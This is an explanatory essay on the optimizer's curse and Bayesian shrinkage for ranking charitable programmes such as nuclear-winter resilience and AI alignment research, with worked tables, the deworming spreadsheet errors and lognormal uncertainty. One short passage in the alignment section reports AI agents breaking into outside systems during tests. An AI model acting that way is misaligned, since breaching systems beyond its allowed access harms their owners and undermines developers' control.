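# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian adjustment when ranking interventions under very wide uncertainty

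## Why estimates for resilience and alignment programmes are so uncertain

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for an option to be worth less than its estimate when someone picks it because it scored highest among several rough estimates. This happens because the top estimate is usually high partly through error. Bayesian adjustment is a standard correction. Before ranking the options, the decision-maker moves each estimate toward what comparable options usually turn out to be worth, adjusting the least reliable estimates most.

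Philanthropic researchers have taken up both ideas because they rank programmes by the good done per dollar, and their estimates for different programmes can differ by a factor of thousands. The estimates are least certain for programmes that guard against catastrophes that have not happened yet. Two examples are resilience programmes, which help society withstand or recover from a catastrophe through measures such as emergency food, sturdier infrastructure or defences against disease, and alignment research, which aims to make advanced AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The two compete for some of the same donors. ALLFED (the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters), a non-profit that works on food supply after a catastrophe, wrote in a late-2025 fundraising appeal that most funders in its field had moved the vast majority of their effort to AI safety, AI policy and AI-driven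 biological risk since 2024, and that it had halved its own programmes and team as a result.

### How researchers build an estimate

A cost-effectiveness estimate is a calculated figure for the good a programme does per dollar, much as a shopper works out how many grams of coffee a pound buys. For a charity that hands out mosquito nets, researchers can count deaths in villages with nets and in villages without, and divide the difference by the cost. Nobody can do this for a programme against a global catastrophe. If the catastrophe never comes, the programme has no visible result, and if it does come there is no second world without the programme to compare. Researchers therefore assemble the figure from parts:

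good per dollar = (probability of the catastrophe × share of the harm the programme averts × value at stake) ÷ cost

In a made-up example, a programme costs $100 million, the catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening while the work stays useful, the programme would avert 5 percent of the harm, and a billion lives are at stake. Multiplying the last three numbers gives a million lives saved on average, or $100 per life. If the programme would avert only half a percent of the harm, the cost per life saved rises to $1,000. A tenfold error in any one input changes the answer tenfold.

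The share of harm averted has to exclude what other people would have done anyway and allow for damage the programme might do. The value at stake depends on whether the researcher counts only people now alive or future generations too. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compare research on foods that need little sunlight with work on AI safety. They find the value of the long-term future so hard to quantify that they express every loss as a percentage of it. They also subtract something for moral hazard, the possibility that knowing a food backup exists makes nuclear war more likely or more intense.

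The $100 in the example is a point estimate, a single number for an uncertain quantity, as when a taxi driver says the airport is forty minutes away. The true value is the good per dollar the programme would actually do, or the minutes the ride would actually take. The estimate error is the difference between the two, so if the ride takes fifty-five minutes, the driver's error is fifteen minutes. Error that is as likely to be up as down is noise. An estimate is unbiased if its error averages zero over many repetitions, like a kitchen scale that reads a few grams heavy as often as a few grams light. A scale that always adds twenty grams is biased, and weighing the flour again does not help. Even with an unbiased scale, the error averages zero only over all the readings, and may not do so among readings picked because they were high.

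Two researchers with identical beliefs can also publish very different estimates if one reports the median and the other the mean. Suppose a boiler needs no repair in nine years out of ten and a £2,000 repair in the tenth. The median yearly bill (the middle value) is zero, while the mean (the total divided by the number of years) is £200. Cost-effectiveness estimates are often skewed in the same way, with a small chance of an enormous value. Denkenberger and colleagues note that the mean is generally much higher than the median for the distributions they mostly use.

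### Resilience spending

Current programmes vary widely in size. In August 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to the AI developer OpenAI, for early warning of pandemics. SecureBio reads all the genetic material in samples of wastewater and nasal swabs, so it could detect an engineered pathogen that no one knew to look for. The grant is meant to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three within a year. ALLFED works with far smaller sums. The pilots it sought money for in late 2025 included a $100,000 growth-chamber experiment on crops under nuclear-winter conditions and a field trial of the same idea at $200,000 to $600,000. By contrast, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September 2026 to the cyberdefence of essential services, starting with American operators, according to The Straits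 Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

Some of the inputs to estimates for such programmes rest on data. The costs are known or can at least be quoted, and within a year SecureBio will know whether its turnaround is three days. There are also records of natural catastrophes. Jehn reports in *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* that volcanologists, who can count large past eruptions in ice cores, put the chance of a magnitude-7 eruption this century at roughly one in six. Tambora's eruption in 1815, which was that size, caused a year without a summer. Jehn gives estimates from about 1 to 12 percent per decade for a solar storm like that of 1859, which could disrupt power grids across a continent. That is already a twelvefold spread. ALLFED lists a 2025 study by Jehn and others that used United Nations crop data going back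 to the 1960s and found that many countries regularly suffer significant production shocks.

The record is much thinner for man-made catastrophes. Denkenberger and colleagues base their estimate of the chance of full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia partly on the fact that no such war took place in the 77 years to 2022. If the annual chance of war were 0.1 percent, the probability of 77 years without one would be about 93 percent. At an annual chance of 2 percent, it would still be about 21 percent, so the absence of war does little to distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of twenty. For a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

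Estimates of the share of harm averted rest almost entirely on judgement. SecureBio stresses that detection is useful only if it comes early enough to set off an effective response, and no sequencing laboratory can measure what governments would do with the extra eleven days. SecureBio also expects that a system able to protect a whole country would need far more money, so the cost of the full system is uncertain too. Resilient foods raise the same problem. Plant Based News' *Plant-Based Biorefineries Could Supply The World’s Protein In Just Two Years* describes an ALLFED-funded study that estimates the cost of feeding people on protein and sugar from leafy plants at $1 to $2 a day in a food crisis. Others can check the modelling behind that figure, but it assumes that the world would raise alfalfa production by 1,100 percent, and whether frightened governments with closed borders would manage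 that is a matter of opinion. To fill this gap, Denkenberger and colleagues sent a survey to 32 researchers on global catastrophes, of whom eight answered, including two who had co-written the paper. The companion model in *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) relied partly on a poll of conference participants.

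Even how long resilience work stays useful depends on a guess about AI. Denkenberger and colleagues observe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every human task at least as well as people, would cut short the usefulness of resilient foods, since it would either destroy humanity or provide much better technology for surviving a bad harvest.

The resulting estimates are wide. ALLFED's appeal lists several by outsiders, including an extremely rough one, by her own description, from Marie Buhl of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It covers a project to show that food production could expand quickly in a nuclear winter. Her central figure is about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point taken off the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. Her 70 percent interval runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, so the top is about 1,200 times the bottom.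 Other evaluators on the list disagree in their central figures. The research group CEARCH estimates that policy advocacy for resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter is around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Vasco Grilo, who looked at famine after nuclear war, guesses that the work is within the same order of magnitude as GiveWell's top charities, meaning within roughly a factor of ten. The two rated somewhat different activities, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

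### Alignment research

One of the larger dedicated funds for alignment research outside the AI companies is the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and 60 projects won grants, with £27 million available in all. The winners have little in common apart from the goal:

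- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, so that people can inspect the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and what it should forget.
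- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

The costs are known here too, and some of the intermediate results will be known before long, such as whether the Stanford method behaves predictably at a larger scale. It is harder to estimate how much a predictable training method would lower the chance of catastrophe.

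That chance is a matter of judgement. There is evidence that AI systems sometimes act outside the bounds their developers set. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, during a test. SecureBio counts three AI firms that disclosed break-ins by their models within about a month. These incidents make the worry more concrete and should raise the estimates of people who thought such behaviour impossible. But they don't show how often break-ins would lead to disasters that humanity cannot recover from, and there is no physical record, such as an ice core, from which to estimate this.

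To estimate the share averted, Denkenberger and colleagues used a method from Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, both then at Oxford. It starts with an estimate of the additional share of bad outcomes the world would avert if it doubled all the work it will do on AI safety. Dividing that share by the expected number of researchers gives the contribution of one more. Nobody can see how many catastrophes the field's growth has prevented, so no observation directly tests the initial estimate.

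That answer is uncertain for two further reasons. First, a donor has to guess what outside money adds, because AI companies already invest substantial resources in the safety of their models, as Zaremba acknowledges in *Resilience in the age of AI*, a statement of the OpenAI Foundation's plans. Second, the research may be aimed at the wrong target. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI funded the Alignment Project partly because future breakthroughs could reshape the alignment problem. If that happened, some of today's work would be worthless, though work chosen for its independence from current methods might be very valuable.

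The two kinds of programme overlap in practice. Zaremba's "AI resilience" includes model safety as well as defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which funds alignment research, also gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 to protect critical infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Still, measurement covers more of the chain for most resilience programmes than for alignment research. This gives some reason to expect smaller errors in resilience estimates, though Buhl's interval suggests they may still be large.

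### An invented example

Suppose a donor has one grant to make. The donor uses a well-studied health charity as a benchmark and sets the good it does per dollar at 1. An analyst estimates that an alignment programme does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity, and a resilience programme 30 times as much. The analyst says that both estimates are noisy, the alignment estimate much more so.

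Because these values differ so widely, it helps to use a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps stand for equal multiples. The benchmark is at 0, a programme worth 10 is at 1 and a programme worth 1,000 is at 3. The analyst states the typical size of the error in each estimate as a standard deviation on this scale. If errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, about two in three estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

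| Programme | Estimate (benchmark = 1) | Position on the logarithmic scale | Standard deviation of the error | Range one standard deviation either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1,000 | 3 | 2 orders of magnitude | 10 to 100,000 |
| Resilience | 30 | about 1.5 | half an order of magnitude | about 9.5 to 95 |

The figures are invented, and nobody has measured either programme. Someone with other opinions could give the resilience programme the high, uncertain estimate and the alignment programme the modest, more precise one, and the arithmetic would be the same. The example also assumes that both programmes do some good, because a logarithmic scale cannot represent zero or harm.

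The alignment programme's estimated value is 33 times the resilience programme's, but its range is so wide that it would not be very surprising if its true value were lower. The donor also knows how much good programmes of this general sort tend to do, which the table leaves out. That knowledge is the prior, the probability distribution the donor holds for a programme's true value before seeing its particular estimate. The posterior is the distribution the donor holds after combining the prior with the estimate. For example, if a thermometer outside a London window reads 35 °C in March, the prior is what people know about London in March, and the posterior is that the day is probably mild and the sun is on the sensor. The donor has to choose between a programme with an estimate of 1,000 that may be wrong by a factor of a hundred and one with an estimate of 30 that is probably right to within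 a factor of three or so.

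## Why the option with the highest estimate is usually overvalued

A donor who uses their one grant to fund the programme with the estimate of 1,000 will probably do less than a thousand times the good of the benchmark charity, because of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even if every estimate is unbiased.

Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, define an option's true value as the value an analyst would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate comes from a more limited analysis, perhaps a $50,000 consulting study where a full one would cost millions. The overstatement is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. The optimizer's curse is that the overstatement averages more than zero over many decisions, though in any one decision it can be negative,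 meaning the option is better than estimated.

### The proof

Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. They may be the same option, but the donor cannot tell. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the best option, since otherwise the donor would have picked the best option. The pick's true value is no higher than the true value of the best option, since nothing is better than the best. Subtracting one from the other gives:

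estimate of the pick − true value of the pick ≥ estimate of the best − true value of the best

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for the best option. Which option is best depends on the true values, not on the noise, so that error averages zero. The left-hand side, the overstatement, must therefore average zero or more. Its average is zero if the donor always picks the best option and positive if noise sometimes lifts another option above it.

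*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out this argument in a few lines. It requires only that the estimates are unbiased and that someone picks the highest. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, be the same size or be independent of each other.

### How large the overstatement is

The proof doesn't establish how large the overestimate is, so Smith and Winkler worked through a simple case. Three options are all worth zero, and the noise in each estimate is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One round of estimates might be −0.4, 0.3 and 1.1. The donor picks the third option, expects 1.1 and gets 0. All three estimates fall below zero one time in eight (a half times a half times a half), so the highest estimate is too high seven times in eight. It averages 0.85 over many rounds. For any three equally good options with independent,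 normal noise of equal size, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 85 percent of the noise's standard deviation.

The average overestimate grows with the number of options, though at a diminishing rate. It rises to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

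When the noise is measured in orders of magnitude, these figures represent large errors. An overstatement of 0.85 on a base-10 logarithmic scale means the estimate is about 7 times the true value (10^0.85).

| Number of equally good options | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Typical multiple if the standard deviation is one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
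| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 110 |

The multiples in the last column are averages taken on the logarithmic scale, so they describe a typical case. An ordinary average would be higher because a few enormous overstatements would pull it up.

In the invented example, the noise is two orders of magnitude for the alignment programme and half an order for the resilience programme. If the two were equally good, each would have the higher estimate half the time. In those cases, the resilience programme's estimate would typically be about a quarter too high, and the alignment programme's about 35 times too high. The donor should therefore be much more wary of a noisy top estimate than of a precise one.

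The count of options has to include those the donor dropped early. Someone who looked through thirty estimates and then compared two finalists has still selected from thirty. If the roughly 800 applications to Britain's Alignment Project had all been equally good, and reviewers' scores had differed only through noise, the average score of the 60 winners would have been about 1.9 standard deviations too high. The applications surely differed in quality, so the real figure is lower, by an amount that depends on how much they differed.

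### When the options really differ

Equal options are the worst case, because even a perfect analyst could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with the same noise as before. The overstatements they printed for this case in 2006 were wrong, owing to an error in their simulation model. A consultant, Tim Nieman, drew their attention to it, and Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction in which the overstatement is substantially larger than they had first reported and shrinks more slowly as the options move apart. The old numbers still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's lecture notes. These are the corrected ones:

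| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the noise | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Chance that the highest estimate belongs to the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With noise of one order of magnitude, a gap of 1 means each programme is ten times as good as the next. Even then, the winner's estimate is typically about 3.5 times too high, and the winner is not the best programme more than a quarter of the time. The problem nearly disappears at a gap of 3, when each programme is a thousand times as good as the next.

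Marie Buhl's 70 percent interval for the food project spans a factor of about 1,200, which gives an idea of how noisy real estimates can be. If her uncertainty follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about one and a half orders of magnitude. If three programmes had estimates that noisy, each would have to be about thirty times as good as the next for the highest estimate to belong to the best programme 73 percent of the time.

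So far, each estimate's error has been independent of the others, but in practice estimates often share inputs. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the higher estimate overstates the option's value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overstatement is zero. Two alignment programmes whose analysts used the same probability of an AI catastrophe are partly in this second situation. If that probability is ten times too high, both estimates are ten times too high, but the error doesn't affect which programme ranks higher. An alignment programme and a resilience programme share fewer inputs.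 They may share a figure for the value of humanity's future, but the chance of a nuclear war and the chance that an AI system escapes control are separate guesses, and an error in either can change which programme ranks higher.

### Effects that resemble it

The winner's curse is an older idea that takes its name from auctions. When several oil companies bid for the same field, each makes its own estimate of the oil in the ground, and the company with the most inflated estimate tends to win and overpay. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, trace this idea to work by Capen and colleagues in 1971. The optimizer's curse differs in that one person estimates the value of many things, rather than many people estimating the value of one. Both can occur in philanthropy. If ten foundations assess the same project and only the most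 enthusiastic one funds it, that foundation resembles the winning oil company. The arithmetic is much the same, and statisticians now often use "winner's curse" for either situation.

Regression to the mean is a broader pattern than the optimizer's curse. Extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones, even when nobody is choosing between options, and this happens at both ends of a list. The programme with the lowest estimate is probably better than it looks, but donors who fund only the top of the list never find this out, because they see results only from programmes that tend to do worse than estimated.

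If journals prefer trials with striking results, this publication bias inflates the evidence about a programme before anyone ranks it, and misleads even a donor considering only that programme. The optimizer's curse would occur even if journals published every trial, but it would not affect a donor considering just one option.

Analysts who hope a field will succeed may overestimate every programme in it, which is a different bias from the optimizer's curse. One way to tell the two apart would be to fund some programmes by lottery. If the programmes drawn by lot also turned out worse than their estimates, the analysts would be too optimistic, while if only the top-ranked ones did, selection would be the explanation. Both biases can occur at once, and their effects add up. This test is not feasible for programmes against catastrophes.

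### A deworming estimate that was a hundred times too good

Outcomes are easier to check in global health, but even there a badly inflated estimate can stay at the top of a list for years. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work backed by the World Bank and the World Health Organization among others, put the cost of treating children for soil-transmitted worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death), which made it the second most cost-effective health measure in the book.

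After months of correspondence with the scholars involved, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) lists five errors. The most important ones concerned a single symptom, mental impairment from one kind of worm, which supplied nearly all of the estimated benefit:

- The spreadsheet counted children at risk of the impairment as children who had it, which made it look 20 times as common as it was.
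- It applied a number meant for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which added a further factor of about five.
- Two severity weights had changed places in the source data, so a mild impairment counted as nearly as bad as blindness.

With all five errors corrected, the cost came to $326.43, about 96 times the published figure. GiveWell thought this was too pessimistic, partly because the calculation ignored long-term effects. Its own best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80, still about 9 to 23 times the published figure. GiveWell had earlier learned of a misplaced decimal point in the same book's figure for another worm disease, which also made the treatment look a hundred times cheaper than it was.

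A simple comparison with official figures would have revealed a problem. GiveWell calculated that the spreadsheet's inputs implied 11.2 million healthy years lost annually to this one symptom among Latin American children aged 5 to 14. The official total for all the worm's symptoms in that group was 31,000.

Two errors in one book don't show how often this happens. Nick Beckstead, commenting on GiveWell's post, thought there was a 70 percent chance that another highly rated estimate from the book would contain no simple calculation error as large as tenfold. Another reader, Will Crouch, pointed out that GiveWell had examined the figure critically and that a search for mistakes in the other direction might have raised deworming's value again. His point is a fair warning about the corrected number, but it also helps explain why inflated estimates reach donors more often than deflated ones.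 A mistake that made deworming look a hundred times worse would have put it near the bottom of the list, where few people would have asked for the spreadsheet. In the same discussion, a GiveWell staff member said he expected more extreme estimates to contain more extreme errors, all else equal.

The deworming errors were misread tables and swapped numbers, not random noise like that in Smith and Winkler's simulations. Selection affects them in the same way, because ranking moves options with favourable mistakes toward the top whatever caused the mistakes.

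### Inflated winners in experiments

Technology companies have better data on the problem because they can repeat their tests. A company shows a new version of a page to a random group of users, compares the results with those of the old version and launches the changes that do best. *MUSE*, a 2025 paper on the design of such experiments, describes work by Lee and Shen (2018), who found that adding up the measured gains from only the statistically significant experiments overstates the total gain.

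In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared 167 experiments with later repetitions of the same test on new users. The original results differed from the repeated results by an average of 1.280 thousandths of the outcome. Moving every original result toward zero by the same rule reduced this gap to 1.121, and a more flexible rule reduced it to 1.012, about a fifth less than with the unadjusted results. This is evidence that the original results were too extreme. It does not directly measure how much the winners were inflated, because the average gap counts overestimates and underestimates alike, and the repetitions are noisy too.

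Bastani and colleagues show how large the overestimate can be when nobody repeats the test. Several countries have tried to raise refugees' employment by using a statistical model to match them to cities. Researchers had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent from such matching, generally by using a model to estimate what would have happened under assignments that never took place. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem in which no assignment could do better than a random one, and the usual method still reported gains of around 60 percent. The matching procedure had sent people to the places where the model overestimated their employment, and the gains were then estimated using a model with similar errors.

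Their simulation does not show that the real programmes achieve nothing. One of the teams behind the published figures has since begun estimating the gains without such a model, and Bastani and colleagues describe its preliminary results as promising. But estimating gains with a model is common. In a sample of 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler's article, 53 relied on this method, and 35 of those used the same model to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain. Using half the data to choose a policy and the other half to check it did not solve the problem, because models built on the two halves can share the same bias. A funder who ranks grants with a cost-effectiveness model and then reports that model's estimate for the top grant as the expected result is doing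 much the same thing.

### Overvalued does not mean wrongly chosen

The optimizer's curse alone does not justify avoiding the top-ranked programme. If three options are equally good, the overstatement is at its largest, yet the donor loses nothing by choosing any one of them. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026). He writes that the person choosing is not making bad decisions, but that a naive estimate of what those decisions will bring is too optimistic.

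Gelman describes a version of the problem that he, Rogard and Lu published in 2007 without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. A decision-maker faces many separate choices between two options, picks the one that looks better each time and adds up the expected gains. The errors don't cancel over many decisions, because each choice contributes its own upward error. If the two options are always equally good, the average overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations per choice, however many choices there are. A foundation that makes a hundred grants this way will overestimate its total impact even if every choice was reasonable.

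Gelman was responding to *The best cause will disappoint you*, a February 2026 essay by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. The essay simulates a charity evaluator who ranks thirty programmes. The programmes' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top programme's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or around 25 percent. That is half the overestimate expected if all thirty programmes were equally good, because real differences between programmes partly determine the ranking. The top-ranked programme was the best one in a narrow majority of runs, and in most of the others the best one ranked in the top three. In titotal's view, when all the estimates are equally noisy, the evaluator should still fund the top programme, after giving the leading candidates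 some extra scrutiny.

The same essay reports that GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the curse, because the necessary quantities are hard to estimate, and that GiveWell believes its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces the problem. That is plausible where scrutiny means collecting more data and rechecking the spreadsheet. It is less plausible for a programme against a catastrophe that has never happened, because further scrutiny may only replace one expert's guess with another's. titotal also doubts that scrutiny is enough when two programmes have been scrutinised equally and one remains far more uncertain.

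In an example from the essay, programme A would truly save 350 lives and programme B 400, but the evaluator overestimates A by 100 and B by 10. A therefore appears to save 450 lives and B 410, so the evaluator picks A. The estimate overstates A's value by 100 lives, but choosing A saves only 50 fewer lives than choosing B would. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this shortfall regret and show that the overstatement always equals the regret plus the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, which here is 450 minus 400, or 50.

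Because these quantities differ, a method that is good for one may be bad for another. In simulations of randomised experiments, Berman and colleagues found that choosing the treatment with the highest measured average did best at limiting regret. When the goal was also to estimate how well the winner would perform, the best method depended on how different the treatments were. Corrections tend to make an estimate less biased but more variable, so a manager who corrects a winner's result may no longer be able to say with confidence that it beats the existing version.

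An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is meant for an option someone chose before seeing the data, so around the winner of a comparison it can miss the true value more than 5 percent of the time. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024) offers intervals that account for this selection. Berman and colleagues found one version of this method stable, but with wider intervals than necessary. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a correction that adapts to the strength of the selection and handles errors that several candidates share.

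These methods were built for experiments, where researchers can estimate the noise in each result from the sample. An analyst estimating the value of alignment research has no such sample and must also guess how noisy the estimate is. The statistical results therefore help the donor understand the problem more than they help fix it.

The correction matters most when a donor compares a new option with a well-tested one. Berman and colleagues distinguish choosing among several new treatments from deciding whether a challenger should replace an established champion. A donor who can fall back on the well-studied health charity faces the second decision, because the charity's estimate has little noise to inflate it. Suppose thirty speculative programmes were each exactly as good as that charity, and the noise in their estimates was one order of magnitude. The highest estimate would typically be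 110 times the charity's, but moving the whole grant to that programme would gain nothing. The donor therefore needs a corrected estimate of the challenger's value, which Smith and Winkler propose getting by combining each estimate with a prior before ranking. This can also change the order when some estimates are noisier than others.

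## How multiplying uncertain factors produces ranges of many orders of magnitude

To correct an estimate, a donor has to know how noisy it is. In the invented example, the analyst put the noise in the alignment estimate at two orders of magnitude. Noise that large usually comes from multiplying several uncertain inputs, rather than from one bad guess, because the uncertainty in each input carries through to the answer.

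### Why logarithms help

Suppose two coin flips decide how much good a programme does. The amount starts at 1, and each flip multiplies it by ten on heads or divides it by ten on tails. The result is 100 one time in four, 1 half the time and 0.01 one time in four. These results are symmetric on a base-10 logarithmic scale, at 2, 0 and −2. In ordinary numbers, the median is 1 but the mean is about 25.5, nearly all of which comes from the result of 100.

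The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of each one, as long as no single quantity dominates the rest. The logarithm of a product of many independent positive factors therefore tends toward a normal distribution, which means the product itself tends toward a lognormal distribution.

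The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so each independent uncertain factor adds to the variance of the product's logarithm. Dividing by an uncertain cost adds variance in the same way, because it only changes the sign of the cost's logarithm.

Analysts often state an uncertain factor as a 90 percent range, with a 5 percent chance that the true figure lies below it and a 5 percent chance that it lies above. If the factor is lognormal, its spread, written σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm:

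σ = ln(top ÷ bottom) ÷ 3.29

The 3.29 is there because 90 percent of a normal curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, on one side or the other. The spread of the product is:

σ of the product = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

And for any lognormal quantity:

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

The median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, a shortcut that Denkenberger and colleagues note for their own inputs. A factor with a range of 1 to 100 thus has a median of 10. Its σ is 1.4, so its mean is about 27.

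### Two worked cases

An analyst might know each of five independent lognormal factors to within a tenfold range, say 3 to 30 percent, or only to within a hundredfold range.

| | Each factor has a 10-fold range | Each factor has a 100-fold range |
|---|---|---|
| σ of each factor | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| σ of the product | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| 90 percent range of the product | 172-fold | about 30,000-fold |
| Mean ÷ median | 3.4 | about 134 |
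| Chance that the true value exceeds the mean | 22% | 6% |

If the hundredfold case described a programme with a median of one life saved per million dollars, the mean would be 134 lives. A donor who gave a million dollars would have a 50 percent chance of saving less than one life and a 94 percent chance of saving fewer than 134.

Some analysts overstate the range for the product by multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends. This gives a 100,000-fold range in the first case and a ten-billion-fold range in the second, far wider than the correct figures. The chance that all five factors land in their top 5 percent is about one in three million. More often one factor is high while another is low, and they partly cancel. The range built from the extremes contains the true value about 99.98 percent of the time, so it is not a 90 percent range.

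A single poorly known factor can account for most of the width of the product's range. If four factors have tenfold ranges and a fifth has a thousandfold range, the product's range is about 4,000-fold. Measuring the first four exactly would still leave a 1,000-fold range. Costs are usually among the better-known factors, so a more careful budget does little to narrow the estimate.

### What the mean depends on

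In the hundredfold case, the top 1 percent of possible values accounts for 79 percent of the mean, and about one value in 1,100 accounts for half of it. An analyst who decides that those rare values are impossible halves the estimate without noticeably changing the 90 percent range. There are no data to settle whether they are possible, because they represent outcomes such as a resilience programme averting nearly all the harm of a nuclear winter at a very low cost.

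Widening a range also raises the mean if the median stays the same. If an analyst in the hundredfold case widens one factor's range to a thousandfold, the mean of the product rises by a factor of 3.4, although the analyst has only become less certain about the programme. A donor who ranks programmes by such means will tend to favour the least understood ones. The analyst could instead hold the mean fixed and let the median fall, which may be better if there is separate evidence for the mean.

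Most analysts combine their ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times, but the resulting mean can still be unreliable when the ranges are very wide. Denkenberger and colleagues used 32,000 samples for their resilience model, with a scheme that spreads the draws evenly over each input's range. With 32,000 ordinary random draws, the estimated mean in the tenfold case is typically within about 2 percent of the true mean. In the hundredfold case, the standard error is about 75 percent of the mean, and most runs come out too low because they miss the rare enormous values. Two people running the same spreadsheet could therefore rank the same two programmes in opposite orders. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent would take about 1.8 million draws.

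There is also a problem with what "unbiased" means on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a programme's true value is 100, and its estimate comes out at either 1,000 or 10 with equal chances. The error averages zero in orders of magnitude, but the average estimate is 505, about five times the true value. This overstatement exists before anyone has picked a winner. With normal errors that average zero on the logarithmic scale, it grows very fast with the noise:

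| Standard deviation of the error | Average estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1.9 |
| One order of magnitude | 14 |
| Two orders of magnitude | about 40,000 |

Smith and Winkler's proof assumes that estimation errors average zero in the unit the donor cares about. An estimate that is unbiased in logarithms meets this condition if the unit is orders of magnitude, but not if it is lives saved per dollar.

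If the analyst in the invented example treated the two estimates, 1,000 and 30, as medians, treated the noise as a spread of possible true values around each, and then reported means, the resilience figure would rise from 30 to about 58 and the alignment figure from 1,000 to about 40 million. The gap between them would grow from 33-fold to nearly 700,000-fold, purely because the alignment estimate is noisier. The mistake is leaving out the prior. Under most donors' priors, a programme 40 million times as good as a well-run health charity would be extremely unlikely.

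### Correlated factors and impossible values

The formulas assume that the factors are independent. If the factors tend to be high or low together, high values are less often offset by low ones, and the product's range widens. In the tenfold case, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair of factors widens the range from 172-fold to about 7,500-fold and raises the ratio of mean to median from 3.4 to about 39. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together gives the correct range, 100,000-fold, only if the five factors always move exactly together.

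When factors are negatively correlated, their product has a narrower range and a lower mean than if they were independent. For instance, governments may cooperate less after a nuclear war in worlds where such a war is more likely. The probability of war would then be high when the share of harm averted was low, so multiplying the two averages would overstate the programme's value.

A lognormal curve also has no upper limit, so it can produce probabilities or shares above 100 percent. Denkenberger and colleagues, for example, give a 90 percent range of 3 to 90 percent for the share of long-run damage from nuclear war that research on resilient foods would avert. About 4 percent of draws from a lognormal curve fitted to that range will exceed 100 percent unless the modeller cuts the curve off.

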